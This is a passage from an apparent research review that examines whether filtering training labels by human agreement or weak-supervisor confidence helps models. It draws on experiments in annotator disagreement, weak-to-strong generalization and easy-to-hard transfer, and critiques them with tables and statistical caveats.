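| Enlarged heart | 3.5% | 0.828 | 0.840 | 0.832 | 0.831 | 0.854 |
| Consolidation | 12.8% | 0.938 | 0.932 | 0.899 | 0.939 | 0.937 |
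| Fluid in the lungs | 6.2% | 0.934 | 0.929 | 0.941 | 0.935 | 0.928 |
| Fluid around the lungs | 5.0% | 0.928 | 0.931 | 0.934 | 0.932 | 0.936 |

Ignoring the uncertain labels was never the best treatment, but it was within 0.01 of the best for three of the five findings. The largest gap was for atelectasis, where counting uncertain labels as present raised the score from 0.818 to 0.858. When radiologists hedge about atelectasis, it may usually be present. If so, ignoring the hedged labels removes true cases more often than false ones, which makes the selection label-dependent. Irvin and colleagues warn of this kind of bias when they liken ignoring the labels to deleting incomplete records from a survey.

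The evidence for a difference on any one finding is weak. With 200 sets of X-rays, the 95% confidence intervals for the two atelectasis scores overlap, running from 0.759 to 0.877 and from 0.806 to 0.910. The researchers also used the same sets to choose which versions of each model to keep, so all the scores are probably too high. They did not match the number of labels across treatments, and every other treatment used more labels than ignoring did.

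### An experiment that separates the effects

*RA-DPO* (Wang, Raeissi and colleagues, 2026) compared filtered training sets with random ones of the same size, and also tested the effects of label errors and of the mix of items. The task was to decide whether a social media post was sexist. Six annotators had labelled each of 6,920 posts in English and Spanish. The researchers used 5,536 posts for training, 692 for testing and the rest for choosing settings. They turned each training post into a pair in which the majority's answer was preferred to the opposite one. They trained models on these pairs with direct preference optimisation (DPO), which makes a model more likely to give the preferred answer.

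With plenty of data, the filter made no clear difference. OpenAI's GPT-4o reached an F1 of 0.821 with 1,661 unanimous pairs, the same as with all 5,536. Random pairs worked about as well as unanimous ones, scoring 0.814 with 2,768 pairs, compared with 0.819 for the same number of filtered pairs. The researchers made five such comparisons across three models and two datasets and found no significant difference in any of them. One dataset, EDOS, took its test labels from expert review instead of a majority vote, so the result does not depend on treating the majority as correct.

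Filtering can do little to help or harm a model that has already learned all it can from the data. Wang and colleagues therefore repeated the comparison with 554 pairs, a tenth of the pool, on two small models, Llama 3.2 and Qwen2.5, each with about three billion parameters.

| Training data | Llama F1 | Qwen F1 |
|---|---|---|
| 554 pairs drawn at random from the pool | 0.543 | 0.533 |
| 554 pairs drawn at random from the unanimous ones | 0.512 | 0.528 |
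| 554 pairs, none from evenly split posts | 0.533 | 0.529 |
| 554 pairs with the pool's mix of agreement levels | 0.550 | 0.530 |
| All 5,536 pairs | 0.596 | 0.566 |
| No training | 0.522 | 0.524 |
| No training, with a tuned threshold | 0.604 | 0.587 |

Unanimous pairs did worse than a random draw on Llama (p = 0.03) but showed no detectable difference on Qwen (p = 1.00). Because the sets are the same size and the unanimous labels should be at least as reliable, the loss on Llama, if real, must come from which posts the filter kept.

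To test the effect of label errors, Wang and colleagues relabelled every pair with the answer of one annotator chosen at random. This flipped 17% of the labels in the random draw and none in the unanimous set. The random draw then scored 1.7 points lower on Llama and 0.4 points lower on Qwen, but still did no worse than the unanimous selection. At this size, therefore, removing that much label noise improved scores by at most two points.

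The fourth row of the table is a control. Wang and colleagues kept the pool's proportions of unanimous, five-to-one, four-to-two and evenly split posts, and chose the pairs that their reliability score ranked highest within each level of agreement. The penalty on Llama disappeared, and they conclude that the narrower range of posts had caused it.

This control shows only that the ranking itself did no harm, not what the unanimous set lacked. The reliability score combined agreement with a measure of another language model's uncertainty about the words in a post. Posts with equal agreement could be ranked only by that uncertainty, which barely varied among the unanimous posts. The mix-matched set therefore closely resembles a random draw from the pool and should score about the same.

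### How far to trust the penalty

A p-value of 0.03 is weak evidence here, because the test compares the answers of two trained models and does not account for how much training results vary. In the same paper, Wang and colleagues trained GPT-4o on two sets of 1,661 unanimous pairs that shared at least 91% of their pairs. The scores were 0.821 and 0.797, also with a p-value of 0.03 for the difference. If two almost identical sets can produce scores 2.4 points apart, a difference of 3.1 points on one small model could easily be chance as well.

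The penalty may also reflect the share of sexist posts in the training data rather than the loss of disputed posts. Before training, the small models labelled too few posts as sexist. Training them on pairs the models had confidently got wrong, almost all of which were sexist posts, raised F1 to 0.582 for Llama and 0.575 for Qwen. Keeping only posts on which at least five annotators agreed changed neither score. Random pairs with the same balance of labels did just as well. At this training size, class balance mattered more than annotator agreement.

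A unanimity filter would probably change that balance, as it would in Leonardelli and colleagues' data. The most extreme example in the sexism study came from filtering by a model's confidence. When Wang and colleagues kept the 1,661 posts for which GPT-4o's confidence was highest, only 10.8% were sexist, and Llama's score after training on them fell to 0.386.

For the small models, most of the differences between the 554-pair sets may reflect how readily the model answers "sexist". The researchers raised the untrained models' scores above those from every 554-pair set just by changing the probability at which a post counted as sexist. A developer could make the same adjustment after training on a filtered set, so a penalty of this kind would be easy to fix. For GPT-4o, however, every form of training beat the best score that a change of threshold could give the untrained model, except training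 on only the evenly split posts or only the posts it was most confident about.

### Why the results differ

Much of the conflict between these studies comes from differences in the share of disputed items in their training data. Three-against-two tweets lowered F1 by 2.3 points when they made up half of Leonardelli and colleagues' training set, compared with training on unanimous tweets alone. They lowered it by one point when they made up a third, compared with training on only unanimous and four-against-one tweets. In the sexism data, evenly split posts made up 12% of the pool, and leaving them out brought no improvement. Leonardelli and colleagues estimate that three-against-two splits would also make up about 12% of ordinary tweets on their topics, so their balanced design made the disputed tweets more harmful than they would usually be.

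Disputed labels do more damage when there is little else to learn from. When Wang and colleagues trained GPT-4o on only the 665 evenly split posts, its F1 fell from 0.724 to 0.653. This setup is closer to a task that people mostly cannot judge, where unreliable labels would outnumber reliable ones. A finding that disputed labels are harmless when they make up 12% of the pool therefore does not show that a developer can safely keep them when they make up 90%.

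Strict filters hurt performance when the model still needed more examples, as with the handwriting, the colon images and most of Jamison and Gurevych's tasks, but they did not visibly hurt GPT-4o, which needed only a fraction of the pool. Many studies did not keep the filtered and unfiltered training sets the same size, so their losses under strict filters are better evidence about small training sets than about selection bias.

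The choice of test items can hide either effect. Leonardelli and colleagues had annotators relabel 1,173 tweets from the test set of a competition on offensive language and found that at least four of five agreed on more than 90% of them. The competing systems averaged an F1 of 0.915 on unanimous tweets but 0.656 on tweets where annotators split three to two. A filter that damaged performance on disputed tweets would barely change the score on such a test. When Tarride and colleagues divided their lines at random instead of testing only on lines with perfect agreement, character error on the test set rose from 5.57% to 10.54%, although some of that increase comes from mistakes in the test transcriptions.

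Whether filtering appears to help can depend on the metric. On EDOS, Llama classified 75.5% of posts correctly after training on a subset with unanimous labels and 72.9% after training on all the data. But its F1 was lower with the subset (0.656 compared with 0.681), because the two versions struck a different balance between missing sexist posts and wrongly flagging others.

Accuracy on disputed items improved little whether training kept such items or dropped them. In the sexism study, at least five annotators agreed on 426 test posts, and four or fewer agreed on 266. Before training, GPT-4o was right on about 82% of the first group and 61% of the second. After training on any of the study's main training sets except the evenly split posts, it was right on 91% to 94% of the first group but only 63% to 67% of the second. Part of the reason is that about a third of the 266 posts had split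 the annotators evenly. The reference labels for those posts are close to arbitrary, so even a model with excellent judgement would appear to get many of them wrong.

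## Experiments with weak AI models in place of human supervisors

When annotators disagree about an item, researchers often have no better label to test the trained model against. They can avoid this problem by choosing a task with known answers and deliberately using a small, weak AI model in place of the human supervisor. The small model labels the data, a filter keeps the labels that look most trustworthy, and a larger model trains on them. The small model gets many items wrong, as people would on a task that is too hard for them, but the researchers know the right answer to every item, including those the filter excludes.

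Burns and colleagues, who introduced this design, did not use a filter. They also trained the larger model on correct labels to see how well it could do. Their measure of success is the share of the performance gap that the student recovers:

(student − supervisor) / (student trained on correct labels − supervisor).

A value of 0 means the student does no better than its supervisor, and 1 means it does as well as if it had been trained only on correct labels.

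### How a learned filter works

Uzunoğlu and colleagues' filter is the small network mentioned earlier, which reads the supervisor's internal activity. In their main experiment, the supervisor was OLMo2-1B, which has about a billion parameters. The researchers marked this model's answers to MMLU, a large collection of multiple-choice questions, as right or wrong and trained the network on them. The network's input was the values the model's final layer produced as it finished each answer.

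Next, the same model answered training questions from five other multiple-choice datasets on science and everyday social situations. The network scored each answer from 0 to 1, and a larger model trained on the highest-scoring answers. For each dataset, the researchers kept as many answers as the supervisor had gotten right, up to 2,000, instead of setting a score threshold. They used the true labels to set this number but not to choose the answers. Every method used the same number of answers, so the random sample in the table is a control of the same size.

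| What the OLMo2-13B student trained on | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 73.8% |
| Random sample of the supervisor's labels | 74.7% |
| Labels to which the supervisor gave the highest probability | 75.1% |
| The same, after showing the supervisor five solved examples | 77.9% |
| Labels on which two weak supervisors agreed | 76.7% |
| Labels that the learned filter scored highest | 80.9% |
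| Correct labels | 81.2% |

The supervisor scored only 43.1%. Uzunoğlu and colleagues trained seven other students, with 0.6 billion to 14 billion parameters. The learned filter beat the random sample for all eight students, by 1.0 to 6.2 points, and was never more than 0.6 points behind correct labels.

The filter in the third row is closest to an ordinary confidence filter, because it uses the supervisor's own confidence. Across the eight students, it changed average accuracy by at most 0.4 points in either direction compared with a random sample. The large gain for OLMo2-13B came from a different filter, which had learned to predict when the supervisor was right.

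### Where the gain came from

One dataset, OpenBookQA, accounts for about four-fifths of the 6.2-point gain for OLMo2-13B. On that dataset, training on random weak labels lowered the student's accuracy from 65.4% to 54.2%, while training on the filtered labels raised it to 78.8%. On the other four datasets, the filter's advantage over random labels averaged 1.6 points.

The filter also did suspiciously well on OpenBookQA, where it scored every correct answer above every wrong one. It came close to doing so on the two ARC datasets of science questions. On the other two datasets, SciQ and SocialIQA, it ranked a random correct answer above a random wrong one only 78% and 69% of the time. Uzunoğlu and colleagues credit the filter's success on new datasets to the size of its training set, about 100,000 MMLU questions. Another possible explanation is that the filter had learned from some of the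 questions it later judged, since MMLU's auxiliary training set is about that size and includes questions from ARC and OpenBookQA.

If so, the results on those three datasets show the value of a nearly perfect filter, but not that a developer could build one for new questions. SciQ and SocialIQA are a safer test. On these, the learned filter beat random labels in all 16 comparisons, but the average gain was 1.3 points, much smaller than the headline result.

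### Whether easier training items did harm

The learned filter strongly favoured easy items. The clearest figures come from mathematics, where the filter judged a 1.7-billion-parameter model's answers to Omni-MATH, a set of competition problems with difficulty ratings.

| Difficulty rating | Problems in the pool | Problems kept | Coverage | Kept answers marked correct by an automatic checker |
|---|---|---|---|---|
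| 1 to 2 | 335 | 239 | 71% | 76% |
| 2 to 3 | 343 | 106 | 31% | 61% |
| 3 to 4 | 224 | 20 | 9% | 65% |
| 4 to 5 | 957 | 37 | 4% | 16% |
| 5 to 6 | 890 | 14 | 2% | 21% |

Two-thirds of the problems in the pool had a difficulty rating of 4 or more, but only an eighth of the kept problems did. The student therefore had few hard problems to learn from, and most of the labels on those were wrong.

A student with four billion parameters still improved on AIME, a difficult competition on which its supervisor scored 4.3%. The student's score rose from 10.9% to 22.0%, compared with 22.9% after training on correct labels. This is weak evidence that learning carried over from easy problems, because training on a random sample of the supervisor's labels also raised the score, to 19.6%. The student is also a Qwen model, and other researchers have found that Qwen models can improve even when training rewards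 wrong answers.

Uzunoğlu and colleagues therefore repeated the experiment with a Llama model as the student and an easier test. Training on randomly chosen weak labels lowered the student's score from 45.8% to 43.0%, while training on the filtered ones raised it to 51.1%, close to the 51.7% from correct labels. The filter helped, but the easier test no longer shows whether the student could handle much harder problems.

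For chess puzzles, the researchers separated the effect of easier puzzles from the effect of more accurate labels. Each puzzle has a difficulty rating and one move counted as correct. The filter, trained on other puzzles from the same source, kept mostly low-rated puzzles, and about 95% of the labels it kept were correct. As a control, the researchers drew puzzles at random with the same mix of ratings but did not select for correct labels. The students below are Qwen models, listed by number of parameters.

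| Training data | 1.7 billion | 4 billion | 8 billion | 14 billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random puzzles, weak labels | 22.1% | 27.0% | 33.7% | 38.1% |
| Random puzzles with the filter's mix of ratings, weak labels | 24.8% | 29.7% | 32.7% | 35.9% |
| Filtered puzzles, weak labels | 25.4% | 35.4% | 38.0% | 44.1% |
| Filtered puzzles, correct labels | 24.8% | 35.3% | 36.2% | 43.6% |
| Random puzzles, correct labels | 23.0% | 36.3% | 37.0% | 39.9% |

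The first two rows show that an easier mix by itself raised the scores of the two smaller students by 2.7 points each and lowered those of the larger ones by 1.0 and 2.2 points. Uzunoğlu and colleagues conclude that the easier mix cannot explain why the filter helped the larger students. The same figures suggest that the mix may have hurt those students, and that the benefit of cleaner labels outweighed this harm.

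The last two rows use correct labels throughout, so only the choice of puzzles differs. The filtered puzzles were better for the smallest and largest students, by 1.8 and 3.7 points, and worse for the other two, by 1.0 and 0.8 points, so the selection did no consistent harm. The results for the largest student are hard to reconcile, because the easier mix hurt it but the filtered puzzles helped. The filter may have selected for something useful besides a low rating, or the difference may partly reflect chance variation in training.

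Results with OLMo2 models are less reassuring. The student with 13 billion parameters scored 41.5% after training on filtered labels, only 3.2 points better than with random weak labels and 13 points worse than with correct labels on random puzzles. About 93% of the filtered labels were correct, so errors alone seem unlikely to explain the 13-point gap. The gap was nearly as wide for the student with seven billion parameters but almost disappeared for the one with one billion. This would be expected if easy puzzles limit what a stronger student can learn, but Uzunoğlu and colleagues report the controls for difficulty only for Qwen, so the cause remains uncertain.

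None of these student scores separates easy test items from hard ones, so a student could improve on easy puzzles and get worse on hard ones while its average rose. The theorem by Lang, Sontag and Vijayaraghavan discussed earlier would guarantee success on the hard puzzles only if they had enough close neighbours among the kept puzzles. Every puzzle has a rating, so scoring the students separately at each level would be a simple way to check whether they got worse on hard puzzles.

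Uzunoğlu and colleagues also tried using each trained student as the next supervisor. The largest Qwen student scored 48.2% at the end of this chain, compared with 44.1% when it trained directly on the smallest model's filtered labels. A better supervisor can solve more of the hard puzzles, so later rounds may bring back some cases the first filter excluded.

### Replacing doubtful labels instead of dropping items

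A developer can avoid training on a bad label without discarding the question. In *Selective Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, Lang, Huang and Li (2026) keep every question but replace some of the weak supervisor's labels with the student model's own answers. They first train the student to predict whether it knows the answer to a question, using a separate dataset with known answers. If the predicted probability is above 0.8, the student trains on its own answer. Otherwise it trains on the supervisor's label, adjusted slightly towards the labels of similar questions.

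They tested this on three datasets of questions, with a supervisor of 1.8 billion parameters and a student of 14 billion.

| Dataset | Supervisor | Student trained on all weak labels | Student trained with selected labels | Student trained on correct labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SciQ | 83.8% | 88.1% | 90.6% | 93.4% |
| BoolQ | 78.9% | 80.9% | 83.4% | 89.9% |
| CosmosQA | 79.1% | 81.4% | 83.9% | 89.7% |

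The method raised the share of the performance gap recovered from 45% to 71% on SciQ, from 18% to 41% on BoolQ and from 21% to 45% on CosmosQA. The best competing method, which changed how the student learned from the weak labels, came within about one point of these results on each dataset and within 0.1 points on BoolQ.

These results suggest that weak labels can do harm even on questions the student could already answer. They provide less evidence about the excluded cases that matter most for a confidence filter. In the examples that Lang and colleagues give, the predicted probability that the student knows the answer is lower on harder questions. The method therefore replaces labels mainly on easier questions, and the student still learns the hardest ones from the supervisor's labels, which are probably least reliable there.

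### When the supervisor and student learn from different mixes

Whether a filter helps can also depend on what the supervisor learned from. Earlier, the mathematical model by Liu and colleagues showed that a student can lose its advantage when the share of minority cases, in which a misleading cue fails, differs between its training data and its supervisor's. The exact condition is simple if the student has unlimited data and the two models represent the cue in unrelated ways. The student's advantage is then proportional to

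k + M × [(t − s)² − (u − s)²].

Here s is the minority share in the supervisor's training data, u is the share in the student's training data, and t is the share in the test. M measures how different minority cases look to the supervisor, and k is the advantage the student would have if the cue had no effect.

In the polish example, the filter cuts u from 50% to 10%. Suppose t is 50%. If the supervisor learned from balanced data, so that s is also 50%, the filter reduces the advantage from k to k − 0.16M, and the student does worse than its supervisor if M is more than 6.25 times k. If only 10% of the supervisor's data were minority cases, the same filter raises the advantage from k to k + 0.16M. The formula describes only the effect of the changed mix and leaves out any improvement in label accuracy.

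Experiments on four image datasets broadly followed this pattern. In one, Waterbirds, the background usually matches the type of bird, and the minority cases are the birds on the wrong background. Adding minority cases to the student's data increased the student's advantage when the supervisor had learned from balanced data, but reduced it when the supervisor had learned from skewed data.

Liu and colleagues' remedy, which retrains the student on the items it is most confident about, helped both when the supervisors were skewed, as described earlier, and when the supervisors were balanced but the student data was skewed. In the second case, retraining on the confident items raised average accuracy by 2.8 to 5.0 points compared with retraining on all items. It also raised accuracy for the worst-served group by 2.8 to 6.3 points on the three datasets where that group was clearly defined.

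The formula does not explain this second set of gains. Liu and colleagues suggest that the student is most confident when all the relevant features are clearly visible, so retraining on those items makes it less likely to rely on a single cue.

### How much good data the student already has

The same filter can help or hurt depending on how many trusted labels the developer can add. Xu, James and Ryu (2026) tested this in *From Theory to Decision Rule* on the task of detecting cancer in images of lymph-node tissue. Their supervisor was BiomedCLIP, a model trained on biomedical images and captions, which labelled 72.8% of the images correctly without training on the task. Their main student was a much smaller image classifier, so the supervisor was weak in accuracy but not in size.

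The student trained on a mix of expert labels and BiomedCLIP's labels. The scores below are averages over three training runs. They use the same ranking measure as the colon-image study, so 0.5 is chance level.

| Expert labels | Expert labels only | With 50,000 unfiltered weak labels |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.579 | 0.846 |
| 20 | 0.662 | 0.851 |
| 50 | 0.832 | 0.846 |
| 100 | 0.868 | 0.851 |
| 1,000 | 0.936 | 0.857 |
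| 5,000 | 0.970 | 0.874 |

The confidence filter kept images if BiomedCLIP put the probability of cancer at 70% or higher, or at 3% or lower. About 51% of the images passed, and label accuracy among them rose to 83.6%. Compared with using all the weak labels, the filter lowered the student's score by 0.005 to 0.007 when there were 20 or fewer expert labels, and raised it by 0.01 to 0.03 when there were 50 or more.

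Xu and colleagues attribute the reversal to a trade-off between the quantity and quality of labels. They argue that a student with few expert labels needs more data of any kind, while a student with many is held back by the supervisor's systematic mistakes. But having fewer labels may not explain the whole loss. With ten expert labels, increasing the weak labels from 5,000 to 50,000 raised the score by only 0.011, so halving them should lower it by about 0.003, or less given that the filtered labels are more accurate. The rest could come from which images the filter dropped, or from chance, since the loss is small and the filtered set wasn't compared with an unfiltered set of the same size.

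The filter's gain with more expert labels is also of limited use. With 100 or more expert labels, the student did better without any weak labels, so filtering only reduced the harm from adding them.

Xu and colleagues also replaced BiomedCLIP's labels with correct labels, 27.2% of which they had flipped at random to match BiomedCLIP's error rate. The student then scored between 0.938 and 0.958, compared with 0.841 to 0.854 with BiomedCLIP's own labels. Making the errors random improved the score by 0.09 to 0.11 without making the labels more accurate. The confidence filter cut the error rate from 27.2% to 16.4% but never raised the score by more than about 0.03. For this task, the pattern of the errors mattered more than their number, and the errors that pass a confidence filter are unlikely to be random.

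Random errors can do more harm than systematic ones. On chest X-rays with 15 possible labels, student models did slightly better with BiomedCLIP's systematic errors than with random ones. Most of the conditions were rare, so randomly flipping labels created far more false cases than there were real ones. BiomedCLIP's labels reflected only whether an X-ray looked abnormal, but this still gave some information about most of the conditions.

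### Why a small model is an imperfect stand-in

A small model's confidence and errors may not resemble a person's. In their mathematics and chess experiments, Uzunoğlu and colleagues asked the supervisor model how confident it was in each label, which is the closest equivalent to asking human reviewers how sure they are. In 8 of 13 comparisons, students trained on the labels with the highest stated confidence did worse than students trained on randomly chosen labels. People may report their doubts better than such small models do, so this is not strong evidence against using human confidence. But people also have weaknesses that these experiments were not designed to reproduce, such as missing more factual errors when an answer sounds assertive.

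The most successful filter has no direct human equivalent either, because it uses the supervisor's internal activity. A developer could try to use other evidence to predict when reviewers are right, but would still need a closely related task with known answers to learn from. When Uzunoğlu and colleagues trained the filter on chess and applied it to multiple-choice questions, it ranked a random correct answer above a random wrong one only 56% of the time, barely better than chance. For judging research plans in a new field, there may be no similar enough task with dependable answers.

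The small supervisors often had an advantage that people would lack. In Burns and colleagues' design, which Lang, Huang and Li follow, the supervisor first trains on correct labels for the task it will supervise. Uzunoğlu and colleagues also trained their chess supervisors on 10,000 solved puzzles. Nobody can train human supervisors this way on questions whose answers are unknown, so their mistakes may be more systematic than a small model's, and their confidence less correlated with accuracy.

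## Experiments that train on easy cases and test on hard ones

Easy-to-hard generalization is how well a model trained on easy cases performs on hard ones. Researchers can measure it by training a student on easy questions and testing it on hard ones. They use correct labels because a weak supervisor's errors would make it hard to isolate the effect of changing the mix of cases. If the student does worse than one trained on the same number of hard questions, the choice of questions must be the reason. These experiments test a confidence filter under ideal conditions, because they assume that people are always right about the items they feel sure of.

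### What makes a question hard

Researchers have measured a question's difficulty by the school grade it is meant for, an expert's rating, the number of steps in a written solution, and how often AI models answer it correctly. In *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Easy Training Data for Hard Tasks*, Peter Hase and colleagues compared seven measures and found fairly low correlations between them, although models did worse on harder questions under almost every measure of difficulty.

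None of the seven measures records how sure people are of their answers. The expert's rating probably comes closest, because a person judges each question, but an expert can call a question difficult and still be certain of the answer. Another measure uses the probability that four smaller models assign to the correct answer. This resembles a weak supervisor's confidence, except that a real supervisor can only report confidence in its own answer, which may be wrong.

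### Early results with a few easy examples

Hase and colleagues used four sets of questions: school science (ARC), high school and college science and math (part of MMLU), trivia that requires combining several facts (StrategyQA), and math word problems (GSM8K). Their main model was Llama 2 with 70 billion parameters. They taught it each task in three ways. In-context learning puts eight or ten solved examples in the prompt and leaves the model unchanged. A linear probe is a simple classifier trained on the model's internal activity. QLoRA trains a small number of extra weights. The last two methods used 160 training examples, whether easy or hard.

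Their measure of success is

(trained on easy − untrained) / (trained on hard − untrained),

where all three scores are for hard test questions. A value of 100% means that easy examples helped as much as hard ones, and 0% means that they did not help at all. The table gives the results for in-context learning.

| Questions and measure of difficulty | Easy | Hard | Share of the gap recovered | 95% interval |
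|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARC, school grade | 3 to 5 | 8 | 96% | 86% to 106% |
| ARC, expert rating | 1 | 3 | 98% | 62% to 134% |
| ARC, type of thinking required | levels 1 and 2 | levels 4 and 5 | 100% | 80% to 120% |
| MMLU, level of study | high school | college | 97% | 38% to 156% |
| StrategyQA, reasoning steps | 1 or 2 | 4 or 5 | 72% | −21% to 165% |
| GSM8K, reasoning steps | 2 or 3 | 6 to 11 | 79% | 19% to 139% |

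Hase and colleagues conclude that training on easy data is usually at least 70% as good as training on hard data. The school-grade result on ARC supports this well, but the intervals for the other results are much wider. On StrategyQA, the data are consistent with easy examples having no benefit.

The gap is sometimes small. Ten ARC examples drawn at random from all difficulty levels raised accuracy on questions of all levels only from 85.9% to 91.8%. But on GSM8K, eight examples raised it from 4.8% to 56.2%. Eight examples are too few to teach a model arithmetic, so they must have brought out an ability it already had. Hase and colleagues also interpret their results this way, and do not claim that easy examples taught the models new skills.

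If training only has to show a model what kind of answer to give, easy examples may work as well as hard ones. The researchers tested the simplest version of this explanation, that examples convey only the format, by filling prompts with trivial questions in the right format. Scores on hard questions still depended on which examples the prompt contained, so the examples conveyed more than the format. A model that already understands a task may therefore need training only on the cases supervisors judge confidently. The results are weaker evidence about tasks the model has yet to learn.

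Transfer also weakened as the difference in difficulty grew. On college questions, training on high school examples recovered 97% of the gap, compared with 74% for eighth-grade examples and 57% for third-grade examples. The third- and eighth-grade examples came from ARC instead of MMLU, so differences in topic or style may explain part of the decline.

All these comparisons use correct labels for the hard questions, which a developer with unreliable reviewers would not have. Hase and colleagues also tested MMLU labels with added errors, at twice the rate for hard questions as for easy ones. Easy data became the better choice once 10% of the easy labels were wrong. In this report's worked example, 5% of the clear labels and half of the unclear ones are wrong, a much larger difference in favour of the clear cases. However, reviewers' real mistakes may follow a pattern, which can do more or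 less harm than simulated errors.

The researchers also found that when hard labels cost twice as much as easy ones, spending the same budget on easy labels usually gave better scores on hard questions. A confidence filter does not provide this advantage on a task that people mostly cannot judge, because confident items are scarce and the developer has already paid for the labels that the filter discards.

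### Verifiers trained on easy problems

Recognising a good solution to a hard problem may be easier for a model than writing one. *Easy-to-Hard Generalization*, by Zhiqing Sun and colleagues, builds its method on this idea. The researchers used MATH, a set of competition problems with five difficulty levels. They treated levels 1 to 3 as easy and provided their solutions, but provided only the questions for levels 4 and 5.

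Training models to write solutions to the easy problems worked nearly as well as training them on problems of all levels. The table shows the share of test problems that each model solved with a single answer.

| Model size and source of training solutions | Trained on all levels | Trained on levels 1 to 3 |
|---|---|---|
| 7 billion parameters, GPT-4 | 20.6% | 19.8% |
| 7 billion parameters, ChatGPT | 31.4% | 30.0% |
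| 34 billion parameters, GPT-4 | 25.6% | 24.8% |
| 34 billion parameters, ChatGPT | 35.4% | 32.2% |

The loss was largest for the strongest model. Sun and colleagues suggest that the GPT-4 solutions, which came from a version not trained to follow instructions, were of lower quality and may have taught little more than the format of the task. Better solutions may also teach the principles behind them, so a missing difficulty level would matter more.

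These scores cover all five levels, so they understate any damage on hard problems. About 55% of MATH problems are at levels 4 and 5, so if the whole loss of 3.2 points fell on those problems, accuracy on them fell by nearly six points. However, the easy set was less than half the size of the full one, which could account for some of the loss.

The researchers then trained verifiers on the easy problems. One kind judges each step of a solution, another judges the final answer, and a third does both. A student can write many solutions to a problem, and the verifier's scores weight each one in a vote on the answer. This helped most on the hard problems. With 1,024 solutions per problem, the 34-billion-parameter model reached 52.5%. Much of the gain over single answers came from the voting itself, since an unweighted vote among 256 solutions reached 46.0%.

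A verifier can also supply the reward for further training. A seven-billion-parameter model trained this way, with human supervision only on easy problems, solved 34.0% of the test problems, compared with 31.4% for a model of the same size trained on solutions at every difficulty level.

This method needs labels only for easy problems, but the student also practises on hard ones while the verifier scores its attempts. Similarly, a developer who discards labels that supervisors were unsure about could still use the questions in training. It is unclear whether a verifier trained on easy cases would judge hard ones as well outside mathematics. A verifier can check a mathematical solution one step at a time, but an assessment of what a body of research implies may not divide into steps.

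### Ten levels of difficulty

Later work found much weaker transfer. Kordi, Nayak and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Generalization Across Difficulty Levels*, measured difficulty entirely by how AI models perform. They collected the published answers of more than 4,000 models to each of six sets of questions and applied item response theory, which educational testers use to estimate the difficulty of exam questions. In the version they used, the probability that model j answers question i correctly is

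1 / (1 + e^−(θ_j − β_i)),

where θ_j is the model's ability and β_i is the question's difficulty. A model whose ability equals the difficulty has a 50% chance of success, and one whose ability is a unit higher has a 73% chance. Fitting all the answers together gives an estimate of both quantities. Because the estimate comes from thousands of models, it depends little on the strengths of any one of them.

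The researchers divided each set into ten equal groups, from easiest to hardest. They trained seven models, ranging from 1 billion to 14 billion parameters, on one group at a time and tested each on the other nine. They then compared each score with the same model's score before training.

The gains shrank as the gap in difficulty between the training and test groups grew. On MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, models trained on the easiest group did well on nearby groups, but their scores fell quickly from about the middle of the difficulty range upward. When the gap was large, training sometimes left a model worse than before. Transfer from hard questions to easy ones was also limited, so training on either extreme alone cannot replace training on the full range.

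The pattern varied between datasets. On GSM8K, Qwen models transferred moderately well across difficulty levels, but Llama models mostly did not. On ARC, training made almost no difference, however far apart the training and test levels were. Each ARC group contains only 117 questions, so changes of a few points could easily be due to chance.

The groups had little relation to human ideas of difficulty. The number of reasoning steps had a correlation of 0.49 with estimated difficulty on GSM8K, but −0.08 on MATH. Answer length had a correlation of 0.56 on MATH, the highest in the study, but −0.28 on MMLU-Pro. School grade was only weakly related to difficulty on ARC.

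### Why the conclusions differ

Kordi and colleagues believe that earlier studies overestimated transfer because they relied on human measures of difficulty. If many questions that people find hard are easy for models, splitting questions by human difficulty may create little difference in difficulty for the student. This cannot be the whole explanation, because Hase and colleagues also split questions by how well smaller models did on them, and easy examples still recovered most of the gap.

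How finely a study divides cases by difficulty also matters, because comparing the easiest tenth with the hardest tenth covers a wider range than comparing two or three broad groups. Both studies found weaker transfer across larger gaps in difficulty.

Hase and colleagues also measured success differently from Kordi and colleagues. Suppose a model scores 50% on hard questions before training, 57% after training on easy ones and 58% after training on hard ones. Hase and colleagues would credit the easy questions with seven-eighths of the gain from hard ones. Suppose another model has already learned to answer such questions and starts at 57%. Training on easy questions leaves it at 57%, and training on hard ones raises it to 58%. Kordi and colleagues would record no gain from the easy questions, although easy data is one point worse than hard data in both cases.

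The main model in the earlier study had received no training to follow instructions, while all seven models in the later one had, and this difference probably affected the results. The later study also has no score for models trained and tested on separate questions from the same difficulty group, so it does not show how much training on hard examples would have helped on the hardest questions.

The lower scores after training need another explanation, since they are real losses from the same starting point. Kordi and colleagues adjusted all of a model's weights over five passes through a narrow set of questions, which may have damaged the model's existing abilities. In-context learning cannot cause such damage because it doesn't change the weights. A developer who trains heavily on cases that supervisors judge confidently is in a situation closer to that of Kordi and colleagues.

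Human measures of difficulty are still the relevant ones for a confidence filter, because the filter selects by what people are sure about. If human doubt has little to do with what is hard for models, the confident subset will contain questions from all ten of the model-based levels, and the student will not face a large gap. But in the offensive-language data discussed earlier, items that people disputed tended to be harder for models too. Kordi and colleagues' tests of large gaps therefore show what can go wrong, but they don't estimate the loss from a typical filter.

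### Competing cues in the test questions

Standard test sets may make transfer look easier than it is in practice. Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026), in *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, point out that these sets often contain no feature more noticeable to the model than truth, and that every question in them has a definite answer. They built tests without these advantages and used them to evaluate methods that learn from easy data, methods that use no labels, and combinations of the two.

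The researchers' main method for learning from easy data is a linear probe. For each claim, they give a language model two versions of the text, one ending with a word such as "True" and the other with one such as "False". They record the model's internal activity at the last word of each version and subtract the average activity for that ending. The probe learns a direction in this activity that separates true claims from false ones. It scores a new claim by how far apart the two versions lie along that direction.

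The probe was trained on "larger_than", a set of statements that one number is larger than another. This is a different and much simpler task than any in the tests. Cases that supervisors judge confidently would normally share a subject with the excluded cases, so a failure on these tests does not show that training on easier examples of the same task would fail.

For the first test, Canavan and colleagues paired a correct and an incorrect solution to each GSM8K problem and attached a cue to one of them at random. In one version, they added to the prompt that a professor had given the same answer as the cued solution. In others, the cued solution had extra punctuation or used the past or future tense. Because the cue was unrelated to which solution was right, it would not affect a method that tracked only correctness.

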